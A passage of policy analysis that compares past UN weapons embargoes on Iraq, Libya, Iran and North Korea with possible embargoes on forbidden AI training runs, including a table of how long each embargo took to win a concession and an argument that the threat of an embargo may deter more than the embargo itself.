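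In all four embargoes, goods reached the target after the first sale through middlemen in countries that had no quarrel with it, and chips have evaded the chip controls in the same way. Having few manufacturers makes an embargo easier to enforce only if someone tracks the goods to the final user. In Iraq that was the inspectors' job, but nobody is responsible for tracking most chips today.

Weapons embargoes are also a poor guide to controlling software, because no embargo can take back a model that the target has already finished or stolen. The nearest parallel is North Korea after 2006, when the Council was punishing a state that had already tested a nuclear device. With AI, the Council would need to act before the training run ends.

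Past embargoes were far too slow for that.

| Target | First UN embargo | First big concession | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | August 1990 | Admitted making biological agents, July 1995 | Almost 5 years |
| Libya | March 1992 | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects, April 1999 | 7 years |
| Iran | December 2006 | Accepted first limits on enrichment, November 2013 | Almost 7 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | None that lasted | 20 years so far |

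The closed data centre needs 48 days for a forbidden run, so its operator could finish three before making a concession, even if an AI embargo worked ten times as fast as the one on Iraq. This comparison slightly understates the effect of embargoes, because they can slow a programme from the first day without winning any concession. Iran's poor centrifuges are evidence of this. But if the target already owns its chips, an embargo changes almost nothing at first.

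The threat of an embargo may therefore be more effective than the embargo itself. A government still deciding whether to build the data centre has a lot to lose, since it needs foreign chips, foreign engineers and probably foreign loans. If the treaty specified in advance which act would cut it off from all of these, and the main suppliers had shown that they meant it, some governments would not start. The low success rates in the databases are not evidence against this, because governments that never start do not appear in them. The record of the chip controls is stronger evidence against it, because a government that has watched the United States ban a chip, allow it and take a percentage, all within a few months, might reasonably expect to get its chips in the end.
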